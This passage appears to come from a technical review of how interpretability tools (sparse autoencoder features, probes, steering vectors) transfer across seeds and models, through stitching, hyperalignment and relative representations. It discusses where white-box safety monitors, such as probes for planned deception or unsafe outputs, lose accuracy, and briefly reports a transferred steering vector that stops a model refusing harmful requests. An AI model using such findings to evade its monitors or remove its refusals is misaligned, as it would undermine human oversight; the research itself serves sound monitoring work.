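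Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar delay in Pythia-70M. They trained three dictionaries and counted only features that recurred in both of the other two or in neither. The share that recurred in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then stayed near 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

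How many features match across seeds also depends on the type of dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of dictionary, all the same size, on the same GPT-2 layer. One type, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces.

| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
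|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design is far more reproducible but reconstructs the activations less accurately. Within TopK, allowing more active features (a larger k) improves accuracy but reduces agreement between seeds. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend in Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, 64.2% of features recurred in both other dictionaries with k = 64, 55.7% with k = 128 and only 3.4% with k = 256, but at k = 256 only about a fifth of the features were active often enough to analyse.

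Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried adding a penalty on large weights:

L = ||h − ĥ||² + λ(||W_enc||² + ||W_dec||²).

Every direction in W_dec was kept at length 1, so the penalty affected only W_enc. In TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of surviving features that matched across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, under the strict rule that both matchings must agree.

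But most features did not survive; with k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of matching features therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller relative increase than in the percentage of features that matched. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would do about as well, but they did not test this.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of dictionaries from many runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK dictionary and had fewer unstable features. This method requires training several dictionaries first.

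Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure agreement across seeds. With suitable design choices, they report, TopK dictionaries on language models reach an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This does not mean that 80% of the features matched. In most of these studies, including Gerasimov's and Lim's, every dictionary was trained on the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues note probably makes features easier to match.

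### Matching directions with different effects

Two features can point in nearly the same direction but respond to different inputs. Lim and colleagues checked for this by correlating the activations of stable features with those of their matches. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best matches, so matched features in their dictionaries usually responded to the same tokens.

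Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a harder test on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He removed a feature from a layer's activations and recorded how the model's output changed. Then he did the same with the feature's match from another dictionary for that layer. If the changes were δ and δ′, the error was

Σ||δ′ − δ||² / Σ||δ||²,

with the sums taken over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25.

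Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary whose directions stayed random. Matching therefore finds features with similar effects much more often than chance, but most matches failed in some settings.

The mathematics shows why a cosine of 0.7 is not enough. If one applies the same formula to what the two features contribute at the layer itself, the error is

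1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' values over all parts of the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The lowest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². With c = 0.7 it is at least 0.51, even if the features are active in exactly the same places. When both cosines are 0.9 it is still 0.34.

A match passes the layer test only if cρ is at least about 0.87. Li found that this test wrongly predicted the result at the output for at most 1.3% of pairs, so it can screen matches with little computation. But the standard is stricter than some monitors need. A monitor that only checks whether a feature is active could still work if the matched direction is somewhat different.

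### Dictionaries for independently trained networks

All the dictionary results so far compare dictionaries for a single network. Dictionaries for different networks can disagree because the networks differ or because the dictionaries were trained from different seeds. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured the effect of the dictionary's seed separately before interpreting comparisons across language models. For two dictionaries on the same Pythia-70M model, the SVCCA similarity between matching layers averaged 0.376, while identical dictionaries would score 1. A similar score between dictionaries for two different models would therefore not show that the models differ.

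*PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations, varying both the network seed and the dictionary seed, with three dictionaries for each network seed. Features from different dictionaries for the same network matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35. However, the features' causal effects were similarly localised across network seeds, so a general property of a dictionary can be reproducible even when its individual features are not.

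Features can also recur across model families. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 131,072 features for the Google model and for Nemotron, a text-embedding model based on Llama. The two models have different activation spaces, so the researchers matched features by their activations on the same 89 million texts. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 had one with at least 0.5. The matches included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. Without a comparison of two seeds at this size, it is unclear how many features went unmatched because of the models and how many because of the dictionaries.

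Another method, called a crosscoder, trains one dictionary on both models at once, giving each feature a single value but a separate direction in each model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) tried it on two independently trained language models with different designs. Many features that the crosscoder treated as shared had directions with low cosines, and some pointed in opposite directions. The study concludes that the standard training objective overestimates how much such models share. But a low cosine between independently trained models is weak evidence for this conclusion. Checking what the features respond to, or what happens when they are removed, would be a better test.

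A fitted linear map can also carry a dictionary from one model to another, as McCann's rotations did between Pythia seeds.

### Which features someone could safely name and monitor

An unstable dictionary feature is still a real direction in its own network, and a monitor can read it there as reliably as any other. But trusting its label is risky, because a feature labelled "deception" may be only one of many ways to divide a region of activation space. Another dictionary might split the same examples among several features with different labels.

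The best candidates are features that reappear in nearly every dictionary trained on the network and respond to the same inputs each time. In GPT-2, these are more likely to represent common phrases, grammatical roles and broad topics than fragments of words. For a feature used to change the model's behaviour, removing it should also have a similar effect to removing its matches in the other dictionaries.

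Training several dictionaries for a large model takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues found that a single dictionary can help predict which features would recur in others. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features with closer neighbours were more likely to recur, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

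Given one recurring and one non-recurring feature, this clue correctly identified the recurring one 82% of the time. Combining it with five other statistics, such as how strongly the feature responds, raised accuracy to 87%. How often the feature is active, used alone, gave 61%. A prediction rule fitted to Pythia-70M also worked well on larger Pythia models but was less accurate on GPT-2. These predictions are reliable enough for choosing which features to investigate first, but not for trusting a particular feature.

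Features for rare concepts are harder to find. If a model seldom represents a planned deception, the feature for it may appear in some dictionaries and not in others, so its absence from one dictionary would be weak evidence that the model does not represent it. A probe fitted directly to the activations using labelled examples avoids this problem, because it does not depend on which features a dictionary found.

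After retraining the network itself from a new seed, researchers must find even stable features again by their activations on shared inputs before relying on the old names.

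## Translating one network's activations into another's

Matching neurons one to one misses a feature that another network spreads over several neurons. Researchers can instead run the same inputs through both networks and fit a function, usually linear, that translates one network's whole activation pattern into the other's. With this function, called an alignment map, they can also reuse a probe trained on one network on the other without new labelled examples.

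### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015 to test whether two image classifiers represent pictures interchangeably. The method joins the early layers of network B to the late layers of network A with a small connecting layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network does nearly as well as A, the connecting layer has turned B's activations into something A's late layers can use.

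Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured the loss in performance as a stitching penalty:

penalty = min over s of Loss(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − Loss(A).

The connector s applied the same linear map at every image position in convolutional networks and to every token in transformers.

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, using six designs. Stitching the networks in a pair together raised the error by at most about three percentage points, whichever layer they cut at. They also stitched a network trained with labels to one that had learned its features without them. CKA between these two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the error never rose by more than three points.

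Stitching can also show that one network's features are better than another's, which a similarity index cannot. When Bansal and colleagues connected the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 pictures to the late layers of one trained on 10,000, the combined network performed better than the second network alone.

Csiszárik and colleagues (2021) joined networks with a single affine layer, which is a linear map plus a constant. They found that similarity indices do not always predict how well the joined network performs.

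### Shared features or a capable connector

A powerful connector might learn the task by itself, so Bansal and colleagues tested for this by stitching untrained early layers to trained late ones. The stitched network performed much worse than the original, especially when the layers were joined late in the network, so a linear connector could not replace what the early layers had learned.

However, this control does not show that the two networks' features match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected layers at different depths of small image classifiers. Accuracy could be high even when the layers were far apart, as long as the sending layer was the later one. The researchers suspect that the connector produces activations that differ from those the receiving layers normally get but lead to the same answers.

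That could happen with ten categories because a late layer may already have roughly one direction for each. The connector then only has to turn each direction into some activation that makes the receiving layers give the right answer. That activation need not include the receiver's usual features for fur or wheels.

A stitch also tests only the features that the task requires. In the four-picture example, networks A and C both have a tree unit, but C has no linear feature for cars. If the task is to detect trees, C's early layers stitch perfectly to A's late ones, but this doesn't show whether a car detector would transfer between the networks.

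*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends fitting the connector to reproduce the receiver's activations instead of the correct answers. For a linear connector T, this means minimising ||XT − Y||², which ordinary least squares does in one step, as Klabunde and colleagues note. Fitting doesn't use the task's labels, so the connector cannot learn a shortcut to them. But, as with Procrustes distance, a good overall fit can miss a weak feature.

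*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, bounds the error after stitching, which connects stitching to the similarity indices.

### Hyperalignment

Neuroscientists had a similar problem comparing people's brains, because response patterns are laid out differently from person to person even after researchers align the anatomy. To address this, Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment in 2011, using fMRI recordings of people watching *Raiders of the Lost Ark*.

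1. Record everyone's responses to the same film. Each person's data form a matrix with a row for each moment and a column for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.
2. Take one person's matrix as the starting template. Rotate a second person's matrix to fit it as closely as possible and average the two, then rotate a third person's matrix to fit the average, and so on.
3. Go back to the original matrices, rotate each one to fit the template, and average the results into a better template. Repeat if necessary.
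4. Keep each person's final rotation and apply it to their responses to new films or pictures.

Each rotation is the Q from Procrustes distance, which minimises ||XQ − Y||². To find it, one computes XᵀY and its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The answer is

Q = UVᵀ.

Rotating X does not change its size, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the trace of QᵀXᵀY. This trace equals Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where σᵢ are the singular values of XᵀY and zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of VᵀQᵀU. This matrix is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when the matrix is the identity, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

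In the four-picture example, network B is network A with its two units swapped, so XᵀY has zeros on the diagonal and fours elsewhere, and Q is the matrix that swaps the units. A's tree readout has the weights (1, 0), and Qᵀ turns them into (0, 1), the correct weights for B.

The two methods correspond closely:

| | Hyperalignment | Model stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Person | Trained network |
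| Measured element | Voxel | Unit |
| Shared input | Moment of a film | Picture or text |
| Translation | Rotation into a common template | Connecting layer between two networks |
| Test | Compare people's responses to new stimuli | Run the receiver's late layers |

The biggest difference is that nobody can test a translation between brains by feeding one person's translated activity into another person's brain. Hyperalignment can therefore show that two people's responses carry similar information, but not that one brain could use the other's. The brain measurements are also noisy, and each voxel pools the activity of many thousands of neurons.

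The common template saves work when there are many individuals. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but ten rotations into a template, one per network, are enough to translate between any two, because transposing a rotation reverses it. Stitching usually fits a separate connector for each pair and direction.

A rotation assigns a direction to every feature, even one with no counterpart in the other network, which is a drawback when moving a detector between networks. Between A and C, the best rotation matches the tree units correctly but sends A's car unit to C's remaining unit, which does not detect cars. The failure is easier to see with least squares, because C's units do not help predict A's car unit and the translated car probe therefore has weights of zero.

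### Moving probes and steering vectors

Researchers also want to move steering vectors, which are directions they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, between networks. Steering vectors and probes must be translated differently unless the map between the networks is a rotation. Suppose A and B represent the same two features, but (x, y) in A becomes (2x, y) in B. Adding (1, 1) in A then has the same effect as adding (2, 1) in B, but a probe that computes x + y in A needs the weights (½, 1) in B.

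In general, a steering vector δ from network A becomes M_A→B δ in network B, where M_A→B is the matrix that maps A's activations to B's. A probe w trained on A needs A-like inputs, so B's activations must first be mapped to A's space by M_B→A. This is equivalent to applying a probe with weights (M_B→A)ᵀw directly to B's activations.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from different model families. They fitted affine maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models in both directions. This gave twelve probe transfers and twelve steering vector transfers.

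AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance score of the target model's own probes. The moved steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept a smaller share than the probes did.

A transfer that keeps 81% of the above-chance part of the AUROC can still make a monitor much less effective. The models' own probes had an AUROC of about 0.97, which would fall to about 0.88 after such a transfer. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch about 63% of positive cases at an AUROC of 0.97 but only 25% at 0.88.

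Transfers can lose less accuracy when the map is fitted on the same texts used to train the classifier. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs* (first circulated as *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models*), studied models that turn a text into a single list of numbers, including models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere. They trained a linear classifier on one model's activations, then used the same training texts to fit a map from another model's activations to the first model's. Across 16 combinations of models and tasks, the unchanged classifier lost between 0.2 and 5.8 percentage points of accuracy on the translated activations.

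### Moving dictionaries between model sizes

Affine maps can also transfer a whole sparse autoencoder from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this between smaller and larger models within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained two maps together, one in each direction, with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other. To use a small model's autoencoder on a large model, one maps the large model's activation into the small model's space, applies the autoencoder, and maps the result back. Because the maps are affine, they can be combined with the autoencoder's weights to give a new autoencoder that works directly on the large model.

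The new dictionary reconstructed the large model's activations less well than one trained on that model from scratch. One reason is that a small model's activation space has fewer dimensions, so the translated features cannot span the large model's space. But in Pythia, starting training from the translated dictionary cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps.

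Features for the structure of a text, such as the last comma in a list, tended to transfer reliably. Features for its meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Steering vectors that made Gemma answer in a particular language similarly worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) translated steering vectors between Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. A translated vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests worked about as well as one found in the target model, though they averaged only 15 responses at each steering strength.

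The models in each of these pairs differ in size but share a family, a tokenizer (the rule for cutting text into tokens) and much of their training data. They are weaker evidence about different seeds than McCann's result, since he transferred dictionary features between Pythia models trained from different seeds using only rotations.

### Limits across model families

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) stitched together a version of Pythia, which is a transformer language model, and RWKV, a language model that processes text with a running internal state. They chose this pair to make stitching easy, since both models have 32 layers, activations of 4,096 numbers and the same tokenizer.

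The best affine maps explained only 49% of the variance in Pythia's activations and 54% in RWKV's, averaged over five layers. A nonlinear connector with 268 million weights raised this to 56% and 58%. None of the models stitched together from Pythia and RWKV layers matched Pythia on multiple-choice questions, and their text prediction became much worse on Wikipedia articles, which were unlike the connector's training data. A model with five Pythia layers and 27 RWKV layers did about as well as RWKV alone. Only one stitched model was significantly more accurate than RWKV, on one set of science questions.

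Part of the loss comes from the connector, which recovered only about 70% of the variance when Kotama and colleagues used it to encode a model's activations and decode them back into the same model. A better connector might therefore do better across families too.

Gorbett and Jana report a more drastic failure in the middle layers. They translated activations from Qwen2.5 7B into those of Llama 3 8B and used Llama's output layer to answer questions. Accuracy was 70% with activations from the final layer but zero with those from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They conclude that the models are linearly compatible only in the last one or two layers.

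That conclusion is probably too strong. The translated activations seem to have gone straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. A model's own middle-layer activations often decode poorly that way too. Sadeghi and Becker translated activations from less than halfway through their models, and the probes still worked.

Differences between tokenizers also make translation harder. Across 23 of Gorbett and Jana's model pairs, the quality of a stitched model's text correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text at the same points. Gemma did poorly with other model families in this test. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, also found that Gemma fitted badly with four other families when they compared models through shared anchors.

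A poor translation may also come from pairing the wrong layers. Most studies pair layers at the same relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, instead trained a connector that builds each target layer from a mixture of source layers. They tested 42 pairings of seven models from three families. For models of comparable size, a nearest-neighbour retrieval score rose from 0.73 with layers paired by depth to 0.83 with learned mixtures. Each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers, and limiting it to one source layer worsened the results. The learned maps also transferred a hallucination probe and a steering vector between models better than the alternatives did.

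### Translation without paired inputs

All the methods so far require knowing which activations come from the same input. Sometimes the shape of the two sets of activations is enough to work this out.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, scale every activation to length 1, so that each network's activations form a cloud of points on a sphere. They then look for the rotation R that makes the two clouds overlap most:

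J(R) = average over all i, j of exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²).

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between point i of one cloud, after rotation, and point j of the other, and σ sets how close two points must be to count. The search starts from a random rotation and improves it in small steps. The researchers ran it 50 times and kept the rotation with the highest J, because a single run can stop at a rotation that isn't the best.

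They tested this by stitching together pairs of image classifiers with the same design, using activations for 1,024 pictures. The table compares the stitched networks' accuracy with that of a Procrustes rotation fitted to known pairs.

| Data set | Known pairs | No pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 31.2% |

Both clouds of activations seem to have come from the same 1,024 pictures, with only the pairing hidden. Clouds made from different pictures would probably be harder to match. For word vectors and for CLIP, a model of images and text, Narayanaswamy and colleagues often still needed some known pairs.

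Symmetry is the basic obstacle. In the four-picture example, network A's activations are the corners of a square. Eight rotations and reflections map a square onto itself, but only one of them pairs every picture correctly, and no method could identify it from the shape alone. Real data are less symmetrical, for instance because some categories are more common or more varied than others.

Jha and colleagues (2025) used a method called vec2vec to translate between text-embedding models without needing the same texts embedded by both. It trains networks to translate each model's vectors into a shared space and out again. The training penalizes translated vectors that can be told apart from the target model's real ones, and vectors that change when translated to the other model and back. The method works across model families, so someone who steals a database of vectors might be able to learn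 about the original texts without access to the model that produced the vectors.

### The cost of a map and of a new probe

An alternative to translating a probe is to train a new one. For two models with activations of 4,096 numbers each, the free parameter counts are as follows.

| What one fits | Formula for width d | Parameters at d = 4,096 | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | d(d − 1)/2 | 8,386,560 | Unlabelled inputs, run through both models |
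| Affine map | d² + d | 16,781,312 | Unlabelled inputs, run through both models |
| New linear probe | d + 1 | 4,097 | Labelled examples, run through the new model |

An affine map predicts each of the target's 4,096 coordinates with a separate linear formula, so it has exactly as many parameters as 4,096 probes. Without further assumptions, least squares needs at least 4,097 independent inputs to determine these formulas. Penalizing large weights allows the map to be fitted with fewer inputs, but it adds no information about directions in which the inputs don't vary.

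The amount of data varies widely. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens for their base models, and Sudakov and colleagues used about a thousand conversations. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted a rotation between a small French model and GPT-2 using 194 pairs of translated words. For 69% of 48 new pairs, the English word nearest to the rotated French word was the correct translation. That is impressive for so few examples but would be poor for a monitor.

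Unlabelled text is easy to obtain, so the number of labels saved matters more than the number of parameters. Gorbett and Jana made the most direct comparison, on four text-classification tasks with three pairs of models each. A map fitted only to unrelated text, combined with the original model's classifier, beat a new classifier trained on 64 labelled examples in eight of 12 cases. It beat one trained on 128 labelled examples in only two. When they added 128 texts from the task, which need no labels, to the map's training data, the translated classifier won in all 12 cases.

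Training a new probe is simpler for a single concept with a few hundred good labels. A map makes more sense when there are many probes to move, or when labels are scarce, as they would be for planned deception. But the map may be least accurate for such unusual concepts. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text and only 13% to 47% on the texts used to test truthfulness and sentiment. Adding unlabelled texts about the concept to the data used to fit the map should help, but a small labelled set is still needed to check the result.

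## Describing activations by their distances to shared examples

A fitted map between two large networks can have millions of parameters, and each new network needs its own map. Relative representations avoid this fitting by describing an input by how similar its activation is to the activations of a fixed set of shared inputs, called anchors. If two networks arrange inputs similarly, this description is nearly the same in both, even when their coordinates are unrelated. A probe trained on one network's descriptions can then be used on the other's.

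### From coordinates to angles

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced the method. One chooses anchors a₁ to aₖ from the data, for instance a few pictures from every category. If e(x) is the activation for input x, its relative representation is the list

r(x) = (sim(e(x), e(a₁)), …, sim(e(x), e(aₖ))),

where sim is usually the cosine of the angle between two activations. The list has one number per anchor, however many units the layer has. One trains the reader, which may be a probe or the later part of a network, on these lists. To use it on a second network, one runs the same anchors through that network and computes the lists there.

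Suppose a layer has two units, with anchor 1 at 0°, anchor 2 at 90°, and an input at 30°. The reader's rule is "signal a tree if the input is closer to anchor 1".

| Layer | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Input | Angles to anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.87, 0.50) | 30°, 60° |
| Rotated by 90° | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.50, 0.87) | 30°, 60° |
| Second axis doubled | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.87, 1.00) | 49°, 41° |
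| Shifted by (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.87, 1.50) | 15°, 30° |

Any rotation moves the anchors and the input together, so the rule still works. Doubling all values on the second axis brings the input closer to anchor 2, and the rule fails. The layer still contains the same information, and a fitted linear map could undo the stretch. A shift also changes the angles, but many networks normalise their activations in ways that keep them roughly centred.

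The method therefore assumes that retraining changes activations only in ways that preserve angles. The exact symmetries of a transformer's residual stream do preserve angles, because they are rotations, reorderings and sign flips. Changes in other parts of the network may not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that the keys inside an attention head, which help determine which earlier words the model uses, can be stretched by different amounts in different planes. This changes the cosines between keys, much as doubling one axis does in the example.

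### Swapping parts between seeds

Moschella's group tested the idea on autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. For each of four image collections, they trained five autoencoders from different seeds and connected the encoder of one to the decoder of another without further training. The table gives the average reconstruction error.

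| Decoder's input | Encoder and decoder from the same seed | From different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Relative representations | 2.78 | 8.16 |

Swapping multiplied the error by about 64 with raw activations and by about three with relative ones. However, the relative autoencoders had somewhat higher error before swapping, and their error after swapping varied a lot on CIFAR-100. They had also used relative representations throughout training, so their encoders may have learned arrangements that suit the method. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

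In *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) used ordinary autoencoders with different starting weights. They tried to match each of 10,000 pictures to its counterpart in the other network using only the relative representations. Cosines worked less well than a distance the researchers designed, and the cosine results depended more on which anchors were chosen.

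The new distance follows a straight line from the input's activation to the anchor's, decodes several points along the way and adds up the changes in the output:

d(x, a) ≈ Σⱼ ||D(zⱼ) − D(zⱼ₋₁)||.

Here D is the decoder and the zⱼ are the points on the line. If one network doubles an axis and its decoder halves it again, the outputs along the line and the distance stay the same. With only five anchors, Yu and colleagues matched enough pictures to fit a good map between two autoencoders. One drawback is that the decoder has to run for every step and every anchor. Another is that the distance doesn't reflect properties that have no effect on the decoder's output, which is a problem for a monitor meant to find something the output doesn't show.

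Another remedy is to whiten the activations, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. This cancels the doubling of the axis, along with any other invertible linear map. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) combines whitening with anchors that are learned mixtures of examples rather than randomly chosen examples. But whitening gives faint, noisy directions as much influence as strong ones, a weakness it shares with canonical correlation analysis.

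Maiorca's thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), collects several more variants. One combines several similarity measures, another starts from a few matched anchors and finds more, and another turns a relative representation back into an activation. The thesis also applies the approach to fMRI recordings of different people given the same stimuli.

### Weaker agreement across model families

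Performance drops more when the models have different designs. Moschella and colleagues trained a classifier on relative representations from RexNet, an image network, and tested it on ImageNet using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The classifier scored 73 with representations from RexNet and between 37 and 44 with those from three vision transformers. Transfer between the transformers worked better, especially on an easier task with 20 categories.

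Of these networks, only RexNet had more dimensions than there were anchors. Anchors that do not span the activation space miss differences along the remaining directions, so having too few anchors may explain part of the loss.

Networks can also perform well without sharing an arrangement. In *Relative Geometry of Neural Forecasters*, Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the motion of systems such as a double pendulum. Relative representations agreed more within a family of networks than between families. Transformers often predicted well even though their representations agreed little with those of the other networks.

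### Moving a monitor between language models

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested whether a probe could be transferred to another model without labels or a fitted adapter. Their main pool had six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, with about 3 to 8 billion weights each. They used three random seeds to vary the data splits, the anchors and the fitting of the probes, but did not compare models pretrained from different seeds.

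For each input, they joined the residual stream's activations from every layer into one long vector g(x). In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers of 4,096 numbers give a vector of 131,072. They then measured its angle to each anchor:

θⱼ(x) = arccos(g(x) · g(aⱼ) / (||g(x)|| ||g(aⱼ)||)).

Using every layer removes the need to decide which layers of two models correspond. Layers with larger activations influence the angle more, because the layers were not rescaled first.

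Bakker and Louizos trained a logistic-regression probe on 300 of these angles, or 600 for safety monitoring, in one model. They then applied it unchanged to another model, which only had to process the anchors once.

Just before the model answered a trivia question with two options, the probe predicted which option was correct. For safety, it predicted whether a separate model, Llama Guard, would label a response unsafe. For mathematics, it predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be right. The mathematics task used a different pool of four models. The table gives AUROC in percent, so guessing would score 50. For the last column, the researchers tried each probe on the other labelled models and transferred the one that did best.

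| Test | Ordinary probe, same model | Angle probe, same model | Angle probe, moved | Best source probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| SciQ (science) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Toxic-chat (safety) | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
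| MATH | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and units, so an ordinary probe can be copied directly from one to the other. Copied probes averaged 48.0 on the trivia tests, about the same as guessing, while angle probes moved between the same two models averaged 94.0.

The fall from 89.1 to 72.5 on TruthfulQA came mostly from one target, Llama 3.2 3B. Probes from other models averaged 46.4 on it, even though a probe trained on its own angles worked well. It was also the worst of the six at TruthfulQA, answering 55.8% of the questions correctly. Across all 36 combinations of target model and trivia test, the target's accuracy and the moved probes' scores had a rank correlation of 0.98.

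One would expect this if the moved probes mainly detect the option the model is about to choose. That option is a good guide to the correct one only when the model usually answers correctly. Probes trained to predict the model's own choice moved almost perfectly, scoring 97 or more. The near-perfect result on MMLU, where the models averaged 87% accuracy, is therefore weaker evidence for a shared feature of truth than it first appears.

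The same explanation fits a test with Llama models of different sizes. A probe from a model with 1 billion weights scored 94.8 on a model with 70 billion, close to the 96.0 of the large model's own probe. The large model's probe scored 50.5 on the small model.

The AUROC understates how much safety monitoring worsened when probes were moved between models. At a 10% false alarm rate, probes caught 82% of unsafe responses on BeaverTails in the model they were trained on, but only 55% after being moved to another model. Performance also depended on the direction of the move. A BeaverTails probe scored 82.9 when moved from Llama 3.1 8B to Mistral, but 42.9 when moved from Mistral to Llama, which is worse than guessing.

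Models from families outside the pool gave mixed results. On Toxic-chat, moved probes scored 87.6 on OLMo 3 but 66.9 on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On MATH, moved probes scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own angles scored 78.7. GPT-OSS therefore does represent whether its solution is going well, but this representation relates to the anchors differently than in the pool's models.

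Bakker and Louizos found no reliable way to predict these failures without labels. Two models' agreement on the distances between anchors had a correlation of only 0.15 with how well probes transferred between them. Moving a safety monitor this way avoids the need for labels to train it on the new model, but checking whether it works there still requires some.

### Angles after a model update

Further training can also make an ordinary probe less accurate. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to detect unsafe prompts in two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests while leaving the probes unchanged. On the model with 3 billion weights, ordinary probes lost 8.0 to 9.8 points of AUROC, while angle probes that combined six layers lost 3.3 to 4.2 points. On the model with 7 billion weights, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 8.1 points and the angle probes lost 0.1 to 1.2.

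The angles alone do not explain this advantage. On the larger model, single-layer angle probes lost more than ordinary probes did, up to 13 points. Combining layers seems to matter, but the study did not test an ordinary probe on the same six layers combined, so it is unclear how much the angles add.

The advantage also doesn't seem to come from ignoring rotations. The researchers compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations saved from the original model, so a rotation during fine-tuning would have changed the readings. Recomputing the anchor activations with the updated model would correct for a rotation, but when they tried this with the six-layer probes, the losses stayed about the same or grew, reaching 6.5 points on the smaller model.

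### Locating a concept by its distances from sensations

One reader of Turner's essay on the genome proposed a similar method for the brain. The distances among all concepts would determine their arrangement up to a rotation, and the known places where simple sensations arrive, such as heat on an elbow, would fix the rotation. A circuit could then locate the concept of death by its distances to these sensations, much as a relative representation locates an input by its distances to anchors.

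The reader cited Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue that links several other words, to show that people share such distances. Players' success at the game shows that adults' associations agree after they have learned the same language and had years of similar experience. That is weak evidence that genes could specify those associations beforehand.

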